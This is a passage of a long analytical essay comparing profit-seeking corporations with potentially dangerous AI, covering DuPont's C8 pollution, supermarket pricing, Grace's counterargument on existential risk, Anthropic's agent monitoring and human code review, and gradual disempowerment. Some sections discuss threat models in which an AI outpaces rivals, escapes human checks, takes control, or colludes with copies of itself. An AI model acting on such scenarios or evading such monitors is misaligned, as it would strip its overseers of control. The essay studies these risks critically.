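The case is much better evidence of how little the neighbours' welfare counted. DuPont set very low limits for its own workers' exposure to C8, and executives were told in 1984 that exposure was within them. The memo contains no similar discussion of a safe level for the people drinking the water. Workers who fall ill are expensive and hard to ignore, whereas the neighbours could put pressure on DuPont only through courts, regulators or bad publicity, and none of these worked in time. A 1976 law largely left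 alone chemicals already in use and relied on companies to report the dangers of their own chemicals. DuPont also hired former regulators.

### Supermarkets that charge the same everywhere

Pricing is a fairer test of whether companies maximize profit, because setting the most profitable prices requires no cruelty and carries little legal risk. *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) studied the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores belonging to 64 chains. A typical chain's shops are in areas that differ in income and in the number of competitors. Average income per person is about $23,100 around a shop near the bottom of the chain's income range and $41,600 around one near the top. But most chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops.

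A profit-maximizing chain would charge more where customers care less about price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. In the simple model that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use, the most profitable price is

price = cost × η / (1 + η),

where η is the elasticity. In one shop of a typical chain, η might be −2.22, so that a 1% increase in price reduces sales by 2.22%. In another, where shoppers are more sensitive to price, it might be −2.81. For a jar of sauce that costs the chain $1, the formula gives $1.82 in the first shop and $1.55 in the second, a difference of 17%. The actual difference between such shops averaged 0.4%.

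DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by varying its prices. Supermarkets usually keep only a few cents of each dollar they take, so this would be a considerable increase in profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found similar pricing at drugstores and large general stores.

The chains could have good reasons. Customers might be annoyed to find that the same sauce cost more across town and shop elsewhere, so a uniform price could be the most profitable in the long run. It might also help a chain avoid local price wars. DellaVigna and Gentzkow spoke to managers, consultants and analysts, who often mentioned customers' reactions and managerial inertia, meaning that managers don't make changes that would be profitable. The two economists suspect that inertia matters more, but say they can't settle the question. If they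 are right, uniform pricing reflects the agency problem together with something like Simon's satisficing.

The chains with richer customers do charge more on average than those with poorer customers, by about the amount the model predicts. So managers seem to choose a sensible general level of prices and then leave the rest alone.

*Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* (Kim and Navarrete, 2026) complicates the finding a little. It reports that uniform pricing is more common for some products than for others, even within the same food category. It also finds that poorer cities have fewer chains and less variety on the shelves, so shoppers there can face different price levels even when each chain charges the same price everywhere.

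Poor shoppers would be better off if these chains did maximize profit. Shoppers in poor areas tend to be more sensitive to price, so the chains would generally charge them less. In an example DellaVigna and Gentzkow worked out, uniform pricing raises prices in the poorest tenth of postal districts by 10% relative to the richest tenth.

### Whether the market does the maximizing

Even if managers don't maximize profit, competition might leave only the firms that happen to come close. The economist Armen Alchian made the classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving would be on that road, although none of them had chosen it for the petrol. An economist could predict where the travellers would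 be without knowing their reasons. Similarly, firms that happen to make money stay in business, and other firms imitate them.

Alchian was careful not to overstate this argument, since a firm only has to stay profitable and keep up with its actual competitors. The supermarket chains that DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied had been in their data for at least eight of nine years, so they were survivors, yet the typical one was passing up $16 million a year. A chain can keep making this mistake indefinitely as long as its rivals make it too.

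Selection could still produce ruthless maximizers if small improvements accumulated over many generations, as they do in living things. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't happen in corporations. Companies compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off smaller companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leading executives, who can't be copied into the spin-offs. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, they will have lost whatever made it succeed. DNA, by contrast, picks up an error in only about one letter in a hundred million per generation, so selection can build on the same trait for millions of generations.

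Yudkowsky is right that companies don't breed, but their practices can still spread. Managers copy competitors, hire people from them and take the same courses. Practices also spread through takeovers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe 114 shops that passed from one chain to another and quickly switched from following the old chain's prices to following the new chain's. The takeovers spread the practice quite faithfully, but the practice was charging the same price everywhere, which loses money according to their model. Takeovers spread whatever the buyer happens to do, and the buyer may be successful for some other reason.

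Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the god of child sacrifice invoked in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", describes competition in which anyone can get ahead by giving up something that everyone values. Once enough people have done it, the rest have to follow or lose, and in the end nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off. This argument doesn't depend on companies evolving.

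One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each of which would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste reduces every farm's profit by $1 a month, so when they all pollute, nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farms use one, each makes $700. If one owner then turns his filter off, he makes $999 and everyone else makes $699. Each remaining owner can gain $299 by doing the same, until all the filters are off and profits are back to zero.

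None of the owners wants a filthy lake. The process doesn't maximize profit either, since it reduces a profit of $700,000 a month to zero. It eliminates whatever costs money and doesn't help anyone compete, which here is clean water. Alexander says the world isn't already like this because people sometimes have resources to spare, there are physical limits to what they can sacrifice, companies have to please their customers, and governments or agreements can stop the race by making everyone keep their filters on.

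The essay explains why a decent owner may behave badly in a market with thin profits, but it doesn't explain well what DuPont did. DuPont's managers estimated that replacing C8 would put $100 million to $200 million in annual profits at risk, while running the incinerator would have cost $1 million. The company could have spent 1% of those profits or less to keep poison out of the tap water without being driven out of business by a competitor, but it chose not to.

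The comparison therefore works best when applied to individual firms, without assuming that they maximize anything. Companies generally want more profit than they have, along with the other aims Stross allowed for, and they give little weight to harm suffered by outsiders unless someone can make them pay for it. The zero weight in the paperclip formula describes them better than the maximizing does. Fierce competition can push even reluctant managers to disregard such harm, but DuPont did so without that pressure and may never have worked out which choice was most profitable.

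## Why corporations have not destroyed humanity, and what that shows about AI

DuPont could do things no single person could, and it showed very little concern for the people who drank the water it polluted. Yet corporations have existed for more than four centuries without coming close to destroying humanity, and some writers take this as good news about AI. If people can live alongside powerful organizations whose goals differ from theirs, perhaps they can live alongside powerful machines too.

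### Grace's argument about corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, turned this thought into an objection. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, begins with what she takes to be the standard argument for such a risk. It has three premises:

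1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and a system with fairly consistent goals may come to make them more consistent.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals for a machine, it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and deadly later, and training may leave a system with a goal its developers didn't intend.
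3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from people. They might do so rapidly, with powerful new technology or by improving themselves, or gradually, by accumulating wealth and power.

Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. In this version, companies are goal-directed because goal-directed behavior is valuable. Their goals will be terrible because nobody knows how to make a company pursue human values, and because a goal like maximizing revenue, which is also her example in the AI argument, can work well for a time and then cause blatant harm. Since a company is far more intelligent than a person, companies should gradually gather power until they control the future. A couple of steps, such as the one about training, don't apply to companies, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them.

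Grace says the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider those problems deadly to humanity. So the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion when applied to corporations.

Grace expects the reply that companies consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough to destroy the world. She answers that the argument about AI then needs to mention these things and show that AI is different. This is a fairly modest demand. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

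Her objection works best against a version of the third premise that uses her definition of a superhuman system, which is one somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Many companies are already that capable at many tasks, so exceeding the best human can't be enough to take over the world. People who fear AI can accept this and argue instead that developers will keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower everyone, whereas companies have no clear way of getting that far.

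Grace also doubts that developers will want machines that pursue a goal without limit. She describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, a system that opens and closes the windows intelligently is further along, and one that builds a mining empire to pay for a better-insulated house is at the far end. Companies fall in the middle, since they pursue profit without maximizing it consistently. Grace thinks buyers may prefer AI systems in the middle too, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

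Grace imagines superintelligent systems trying to maximize Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. People would buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it was too much. Murdering all humans would never look like the best strategy, partly because taking over the world is extremely difficult and takes enormous resources. But Grace concedes that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her, and says how much easier is an empirical question. If it became easy enough, taking over the world could be a good way to pursue the same goal.

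### A more optimistic essay

*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short essay on the website Edge, goes further than Grace. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have done great damage, but also as a great force for good, because they compete to provide useful things and mostly obey the law. It predicts that boards will delegate more and more decisions to computers until machines run the companies. It expects human life to stay much the same, except that goods would be cheaper and people would have more leisure.

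It argues that machines will behave because they will need money. The first ones with superhuman intelligence will be expensive and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they will have to cover their costs by providing what people want.

This would restrain the machines, but only as long as people were their best source of income. A machine-run mining company could sell metal to a machine-run chip maker and buy chips in return, and neither would need a human customer. The essay says machines will be motivated to cater to humans "at least for a while", but doesn't say what would happen after that.

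### What a large group of people can't do

Grace asked how companies and AI differ, and Yudkowsky had already listed many of the differences in his Arbital entry. He grants that companies are superhuman at work that can be split among thousands of people working at the same time. His example, like Stross's, is Boeing designing an airliner.

Other work can't be divided up this way. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to play the board game Go in 2010. It could let its best player choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

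Adding people also doesn't make any of them think faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the limit. If a fraction *p* of a job can be shared among *n* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, they finish it faster than one worker would by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If a job would take one person 100 days, and 90 days of that work can be shared, ten people can finish it in 19 days (10 for the sequential part and 9 for the shared part). A thousand people would still need slightly more than 10 days, and adding more people can never bring the time below 10 days. But if each worker is ten times faster, the sequential part takes one day instead of ten, and a team of ten finishes in less than two days.

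Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thinks a big part of why governments can control companies is that companies are slow to react. He distinguishes throughput, which is how much work a system gets through in a given time, from latency, which is how long a single piece of work takes. Posting someone a disk full of data has high throughput but also high latency, since nothing arrives for days. Companies also have high latency, even though they can do a huge amount of thinking in a month.

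AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, compares companies with the three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom described in his book *Superintelligence*:

- Speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster. Companies don't have it, because no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute.
- Collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. Companies come closest to this, since they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.
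- Quality superintelligence has better thoughts, not just faster or more numerous ones. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did.

A commenter on this article suggested that a group of people, if organized cleverly enough, could produce thoughts as deep as those of a greater mind. Science is perhaps an example, since ordinary researchers have worked out things that no genius could have discovered alone, though it took them generations.

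Miles made a simple model of how much a group can gain by having everyone suggest an idea and choosing the best. He assumed that the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them score between 80 and 120. If everyone's ideas are independent, the standard formula for the best of many draws gives these averages:

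| Number of people suggesting an idea | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles reports lower figures from his simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation closer to 10. In both sets of figures, each tenfold increase in the number of people raises the best score by less than the one before. A machine whose ordinary ideas scored 250 would usually beat the best suggestion from the whole human race.

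Miles points out that the model overestimates what companies can do, because people in the same company tend to think of the same things, and someone has to recognize the best idea when it comes up. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator at first took for a mistake but that proved crucial to winning the game. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have made this move, because its human decision-makers would have rejected it.

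This limit on what companies can do also makes them easier to restrain. Regulators, journalists and competitors can usually understand a plan if the company's directors can. Yudkowsky makes an exception for companies whose researchers know something nobody else does, as DuPont's did about C8.

### Whether companies improve themselves

Yudkowsky also argues that companies do little to improve their own intelligence. Almost all of it belongs to their employees, whose brains they can't redesign. When companies try to improve how they think, they tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy. An AI, however, might be able to rewrite the procedures it thinks with, which could start the intelligence explosion that Chiang finds implausible.

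*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an older blog post, disputes this. It counts an organization's computers as part of the organization. A company that needs to think better can hire analysts, buy computing power or pay for AI research, so the post concludes that many organizations are already smarter than humans and are working to become smarter still. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Yudkowsky on AI risk, replied that organizations aren't better than people at everything, and that their members' brains can't grow larger than a skull, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The post answers that organizations can already own warehouses of computers.

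One reader objected that organizations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another replied, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both points seem right. But the post's reassuring title doesn't follow from its argument. According to the post itself, we should be concerned if organizations can improve themselves and some of them have bad goals.

This disagreement was mostly theoretical when the post appeared, because the computers companies could buy had little ability to reason independently. Miles avoided the problem by assuming that companies don't use AI, since the comparison would otherwise be circular. That assumption no longer holds for companies that develop AI.

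### Speed and numbers in 2026

In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported that AI agents using Anthropic's Claude had rewritten his software Bun in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. Bun is a set of tools for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The agents moved its 535,496 lines of code from a language called Zig to Rust, a language that prevents certain memory errors.

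Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate one language into the other, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At one stage he ran 64 instances of Claude in four groups of 16. For each instance that wrote code, at least two others checked the code for mistakes. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Even if all 64 instances had been writing, that would be about 20 lines a minute each, which no programmer could keep up for long.

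This comparison needs caution because Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who discloses both facts, and the year is only his estimate. The job also suited the method unusually well and, in Yudkowsky's terms, was more like designing an airliner than playing Go. It was a translation of a finished program, it divided neatly into files, and existing tests with about a million checks could show whether the result worked.

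The sequential part of the work still took time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the code in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing around 1,600 compilation errors. That leaves more than eight days for everything else, such as making the program run and pass its tests.

Two minutes into the full run, Sumner's copies began undoing one another's work by running commands that affected files they shared, so they lacked the perfect coordination Yudkowsky expected among the copies a paperclip maximizer would make of itself. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid these commands, and the work resumed. Two departments in a company can also interfere with each other, but the company usually can't solve the problem by changing a few sentences that every employee will then follow.

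Anthropic also uses Claude to develop its own AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A company would need years to find and train 30,000 engineers. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

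Anthropic made these measurements itself, and it says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. Still, the measurements weaken Yudkowsky's observation that companies show little interest in fundamental self-improvement. Anthropic can redesign Claude in a way that it can't redesign its employees' brains, and Claude now does a good deal of the redesign work.

People still slow the process down. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. Reviewing code gives people some control, but a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of it.

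Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It also says even self-improving AI couldn't speed up some things, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or reaching the date when the constitution allows an election.

### Which restraints depend on people

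The people inside a company restrain it, and so does the world around it. An AI system has no people inside it, although people may own or supervise it.

| What restrains a company | Does it depend on people inside? | Would it restrain an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees refuse orders or tell outsiders | Yes | Only if developers can train AI to do the same |
| Decisions take human time | Yes | Less and less |
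| People could have thought of its plans | Yes | Until AI can outthink people |
| It has to hire people in order to grow | Yes | No, though it needs chips and electricity |
| Directors fear prison and disgrace | Yes | Only through its owners |
| Rivals and governments are about as capable | No | Unless one system gets far ahead |
| Customers have to be willing to pay | No | While it needs people's money |
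| Experiments and construction take time | No | Yes, though it may need fewer experiments |

Yudkowsky thinks companies don't wipe out humanity mainly because their employees would balk at being turned into paperclips. He admits that some companies, such as those selling tobacco, have behaved psychopathically, and he can imagine a board trapping itself into pressing a button that would turn its employees into paperclips. But he argues that most companies don't act against the personal interests of everyone in them.

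This is a better explanation of why companies haven't killed everyone than of why they don't do worse things to outsiders. DuPont's executives were not poisoning themselves, at least not knowingly, when they went against their medical and legal departments.

Adding people to a group raises the chance that someone will refuse to go along with wrongdoing more than adding copies of an AI does. Suppose each of 1,000 employees who know about a crime has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they were identical copies in identical circumstances, they would all report it or all keep quiet, and the chance would stay at one in a thousand. Real AI agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because their circumstances differ. Sumner gave AI reviewers only the code and told them to assume it was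 wrong, and they found mistakes that other instances of the same model had made. But he had asked them to look for mistakes, and it is less clear that they would object to something the model was generally inclined to do.

Developers can monitor an AI's thoughts and actions more closely than any company could monitor its employees'. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action its agents take on the platform before they carry it out. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. But nearly all the monitoring is automated, so people who rely on it are trusting software to identify what matters.

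Rivals restrain companies no matter who works for them. Yudkowsky points out that a company faces other companies of equal size, alliances of larger ones, governments and public opinion, all made up of people who think at the same speed. He fears that an AI could escape this balance. If two projects were two months apart and the leading AI began to think 100 times faster than people, it could do nearly 17 years' worth of thinking before its rival caught up. It might use that time to invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had imagined, and then it would not need to bargain with anyone.

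If no AI system got far ahead of the others, people might use some systems to keep others in check, as companies keep one another in check now. This would depend on the systems helping people rather than each other. Copies of the same model may cooperate more easily than rival companies do, although secret cooperation is difficult for anyone.

Grace's objection can therefore be answered, but the answer depends on how AI develops. Most of the restraints in the table that come from people inside the company are already weaker for AI, or rely on training that doesn't yet work reliably. The outside restraints could be enough if AI improves gradually and several developers remain similarly capable. We can't tell from the record of corporations whether that will happen.

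### Whether governments are the better comparison

Grace could have chosen governments, which are a more dangerous kind of organization. The American federal government has an army and spends roughly ten times as much each year as the largest company takes in. It seems odd to study what very powerful organizations do by examining companies and leaving out the governments that restrain them.

The record of governments is much less reassuring. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of people through wars, massacres and famines. Human officials and soldiers carried this out, and most of them did not refuse. Several governments also built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and came close to using them by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that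 it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The safety of a great many people had depended on his judgment, which an automated system might not have matched.

Companies might have behaved like paperclip maximizers if governments had let them. The East India Company, a British trading corporation, had an army of about a quarter of a million soldiers in the early nineteenth century and ruled much of India. Its rule was often brutal and ended when the British government took over in 1858. Modern companies may be tolerable largely because governments don't let them have armies.

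The Edge essay also argues that governments are more dangerous, and predicts that they will have the first superintelligent machines. It reasons that companies have to obey laws, whereas governments make their own. It adds that governments compete by means such as taxation, subterfuge and war, and that even the best of them have used torture when they thought their survival was at stake.

Governments haven't destroyed humanity either, so Grace could include them in her argument and keep its conclusion, but the argument would be much less comforting. Someone deciding how much power to give a new kind of agent would conclude from companies that the risk is manageable, but from governments that it depends heavily on who can stop the agent once it has an army.

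### Harm that takes decades

The comparison may also look reassuring because corporate harm is slow. Stuart Russell said that the fossil fuel industry had "won", and climate change is probably the best case for his view. In 1965, scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels could change the climate. Governments signed a climate treaty 27 years later, in 1992. Since then, annual emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half, and the Earth is now more than 1°C warmer than it was in the late nineteenth century.

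The people inside oil companies live on the same planet as everyone else, but this didn't make them refuse to produce oil. Yudkowsky's imaginary directors know that pressing the button will kill them, whereas an oil company's directors approve one more oil field, which will warm the planet by an amount too small to measure, and much of the damage will come after they retire. Employees' desire to protect themselves is therefore a weak restraint on this kind of harm.

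But climate change is weaker evidence against Grace than it may seem. It will kill many people, but few climate scientists expect it to kill everyone. Companies also share the blame with governments and customers. Saudi Aramco and Coal India, two of the world's largest fossil fuel producers, are mostly state-owned, and the Soviet Union, which had no corporate shareholders, burned enormous amounts of coal. Billions of people wanted cheap energy and would have looked for it under any economic system.

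Because the harm is slow, people have also had time to respond. They have taxed carbon in some countries and made solar power cheap, though they could have done both much sooner. Grace's phrase about keeping problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", describes this fairly well.

Sumner's agents did their work in about a thirtieth of the time he thought people would need. At that rate, the 27 years between the warning to Johnson and the climate treaty would shrink to about ten months. The oil industry could not have moved that fast because it has to drill wells and lay pipelines, and an AI that needed factories would face similar delays. But an AI that did its damage through software would avoid them, and governments might have less than a year to go from a warning to a treaty.

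## Profit-seeking companies as the builders of AI

Profit-seeking companies are building AI, yet people who compare companies with dangerous machines tend to treat the two as separate and ask what one can teach us about the other. If a company gives little weight to outsiders and its rivals are in a hurry, it may release a dangerous AI system for much the same reasons that DuPont went without an incinerator.

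### Lovely's case against the AI industry

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone, and complains that the left has mostly ignored it. He argues that the pursuit of profit makes such a disaster more likely, because the companies collect the revenue while everyone shares the risk.

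Even a company that calculates carefully could gain by releasing an AI system too early. Suppose it would earn an extra $500 million by releasing the system before finishing its safety tests, but this would add a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the extra earnings. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, and limited liability protects its shareholders from the rest. Its own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it gains by releasing the system early.

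Competition makes it more tempting to release AI early. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees objected and one called Bard a pathological liar. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he didn't think intentions particularly mattered under such intense pressure. A developer at a leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders expected AI to make money unnecessary, so they sought profit mainly to raise funds, but that investors then pressed them for profit anyway.

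Lovely also explains why an off switch might not help much. An AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so its owners would have a very strong incentive to leave it on. He thinks shutting down the New York Stock Exchange might be easier.

Lovely's most dramatic example is the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, 17 November 2023. The board that fired him had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. By Monday, Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, was offering jobs to all the staff, and most of them threatened to accept. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. Lovely concedes that the board seems to have acted out of a general mistrust of Altman rather than an immediate worry about safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of who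 had power at OpenAI than of safety losing to profit.

Two of the people Lovely interviewed discussed where a profit-driven economy could lead. Markus Anderljung, of the research group GovAI, wrote that anyone worried about capitalism now should worry more about an economy run by AI systems that companies had trained to maximize profit. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought a perfectly efficient market economy would have no humans in it, because "humans are just very inefficient creatures for making money". On this view, fear of companies is compatible with fear of a paperclip maximizer, because a company is the most likely builder of one.

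Lovely ends by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity", which is an overstatement. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. States that fear their rivals can cut corners as readily as companies do, and China's government is promoting AI for its own reasons. Lovely's argument is stronger as a description of the present, because the leading American AI laboratories are companies, and workers can't vote out the management of a company that lays them all off.

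In *Is AI the Paperclip?*, an essay quoted by Nielsen (2026), the writer Nicholas Carr compares the companies' investors and customers to the paperclip maximizer. He suggests reading Bostrom's story as a fable about people making AIs, not AIs making paperclips, and asks whether we are not "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI. Lovely's article gives this some support, reporting that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks solar panels and data centres will probably cover the entire surface of the Earth.

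Carr's fable describes the scale of spending on AI well, but not the motive. A true AI maximizer would keep building data centres at a loss, whereas most investors put money into AI because they expect more money back. If the returns disappointed them, they would stop, as British investors stopped building railways after the boom of the 1840s.

### An economy with nobody in it

Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, which accuses a tiny group of people of trying to make the rest of us obsolete. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), begins with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give his problems to Claude. It bothers him that they no longer treat him as an authority, not that Claude solves the problems in minutes.

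*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on Slate Star Codex, describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company pursues profit, but for everyone involved, profit is a means to these other goals.

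The company then replaces the inventor with a program that designs batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm. Each replacement raises profits. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The company no longer benefits anyone, even though nobody made a mistake or gave a machine a strange goal.

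Alexander's simplest version has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they can trade without any human customer. Suppose a robot contains one tonne of steel and mines enough ore for three tonnes before it wears out. If the companies turn all their steel into robots, each generation is three times as large as the last, and after ten generations 59,049 robots have replaced the original one. The effect on the world is the same as a paperclip maximizer's, although neither company aims to fill the world with robots.

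He then raises an objection to his own argument. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones had to sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to a person, as should every chain of shareholders. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop of steel and robots, so one would have to arise by accident.

He still worries that a long chain of companies could gradually lose its purpose. If there are a hundred companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each serves the next one's needs slightly imperfectly, the mine may end up doing something nobody wants. If each link preserved 99% of the purpose, for example, a hundred links would preserve only about 37%. His real-life example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders profit from tiny delays in the signals between the two markets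 but have no other obvious purpose.

Even if people kept all the shares, Alexander thinks automated companies would be very hard to regulate. A government can fine Uber or arrest its executives, but it would have no office to raid if someone wrote a ride-sharing program that took payment in cryptocurrency and paid strangers to run it on their computers. Rules against particular harms would also work less well if the company were smarter than the people who wrote the rules. Regulating companies would change from a political problem into the technical problem of giving machines good goals, which he considers harder.

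A commenter, Graeme, objected that nobody can automate the consumer. Seven billion people were buying things, and even if most of them lost their incomes, the owners of the first AI systems would still be rich and want things. This seems right as long as the owners control their property. But an economy that serves a few million owners could be a disaster for everyone else and still have a human purpose in Alexander's sense. Alexander didn't expect the ascended economy to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around such machines.

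### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't need closed loops or a superintelligence. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second, which we hardly notice because it has always been true, is that these institutions can't run without people, so they must keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

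Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Most people can buy coffee because someone will pay for their work. If AI does the work instead, the wages stop, and companies lose much of their reason to make what those people want. A company that requires people to check its machines' decisions will be slower than its rivals and may lose to them.

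Workers might have little warning that automation will lower their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while companies automate the first tasks, then collapse before companies automate the last ones. After a decade of pay rises, a worker could reasonably conclude that automation was good for workers.

States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such governments can often ignore their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and if it used machines as police and soldiers, it would not need people willing to fire on a crowd.

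Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income wouldn't solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. The companies would also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the mildest outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food, because machines make more profitable use of the same resources.

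This argument is quite different from Bostrom's because it doesn't require an AI system to disobey anyone. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, and the owners could all be responding sensibly to their competitors. If the argument is right, solving reward hacking would not be enough to keep people in control.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who are no longer needed will lose power. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on their pensions. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. These examples suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades. They are not decisive, since pensioners have working children who expect to grow old, and Norway had strong democratic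 institutions before it found oil.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society where changes reinforce one another and lead towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history rarely works like this, because people interpret a new technology, form movements for and against it, and change its course. He expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

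This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that other institutions will work against whoever tries to defend one. Still, Jedlička is right that opposition already exists. People marched against AI in San Francisco in July 2026, and the Hollywood unions had already won limits on generative AI. His alternative, a major social conflict, could also end badly.

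### Whether AI companies can hold back

Lovely doubts that a company can hold back for long while its rivals press on, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Events in 2026 provide evidence for and against their view.

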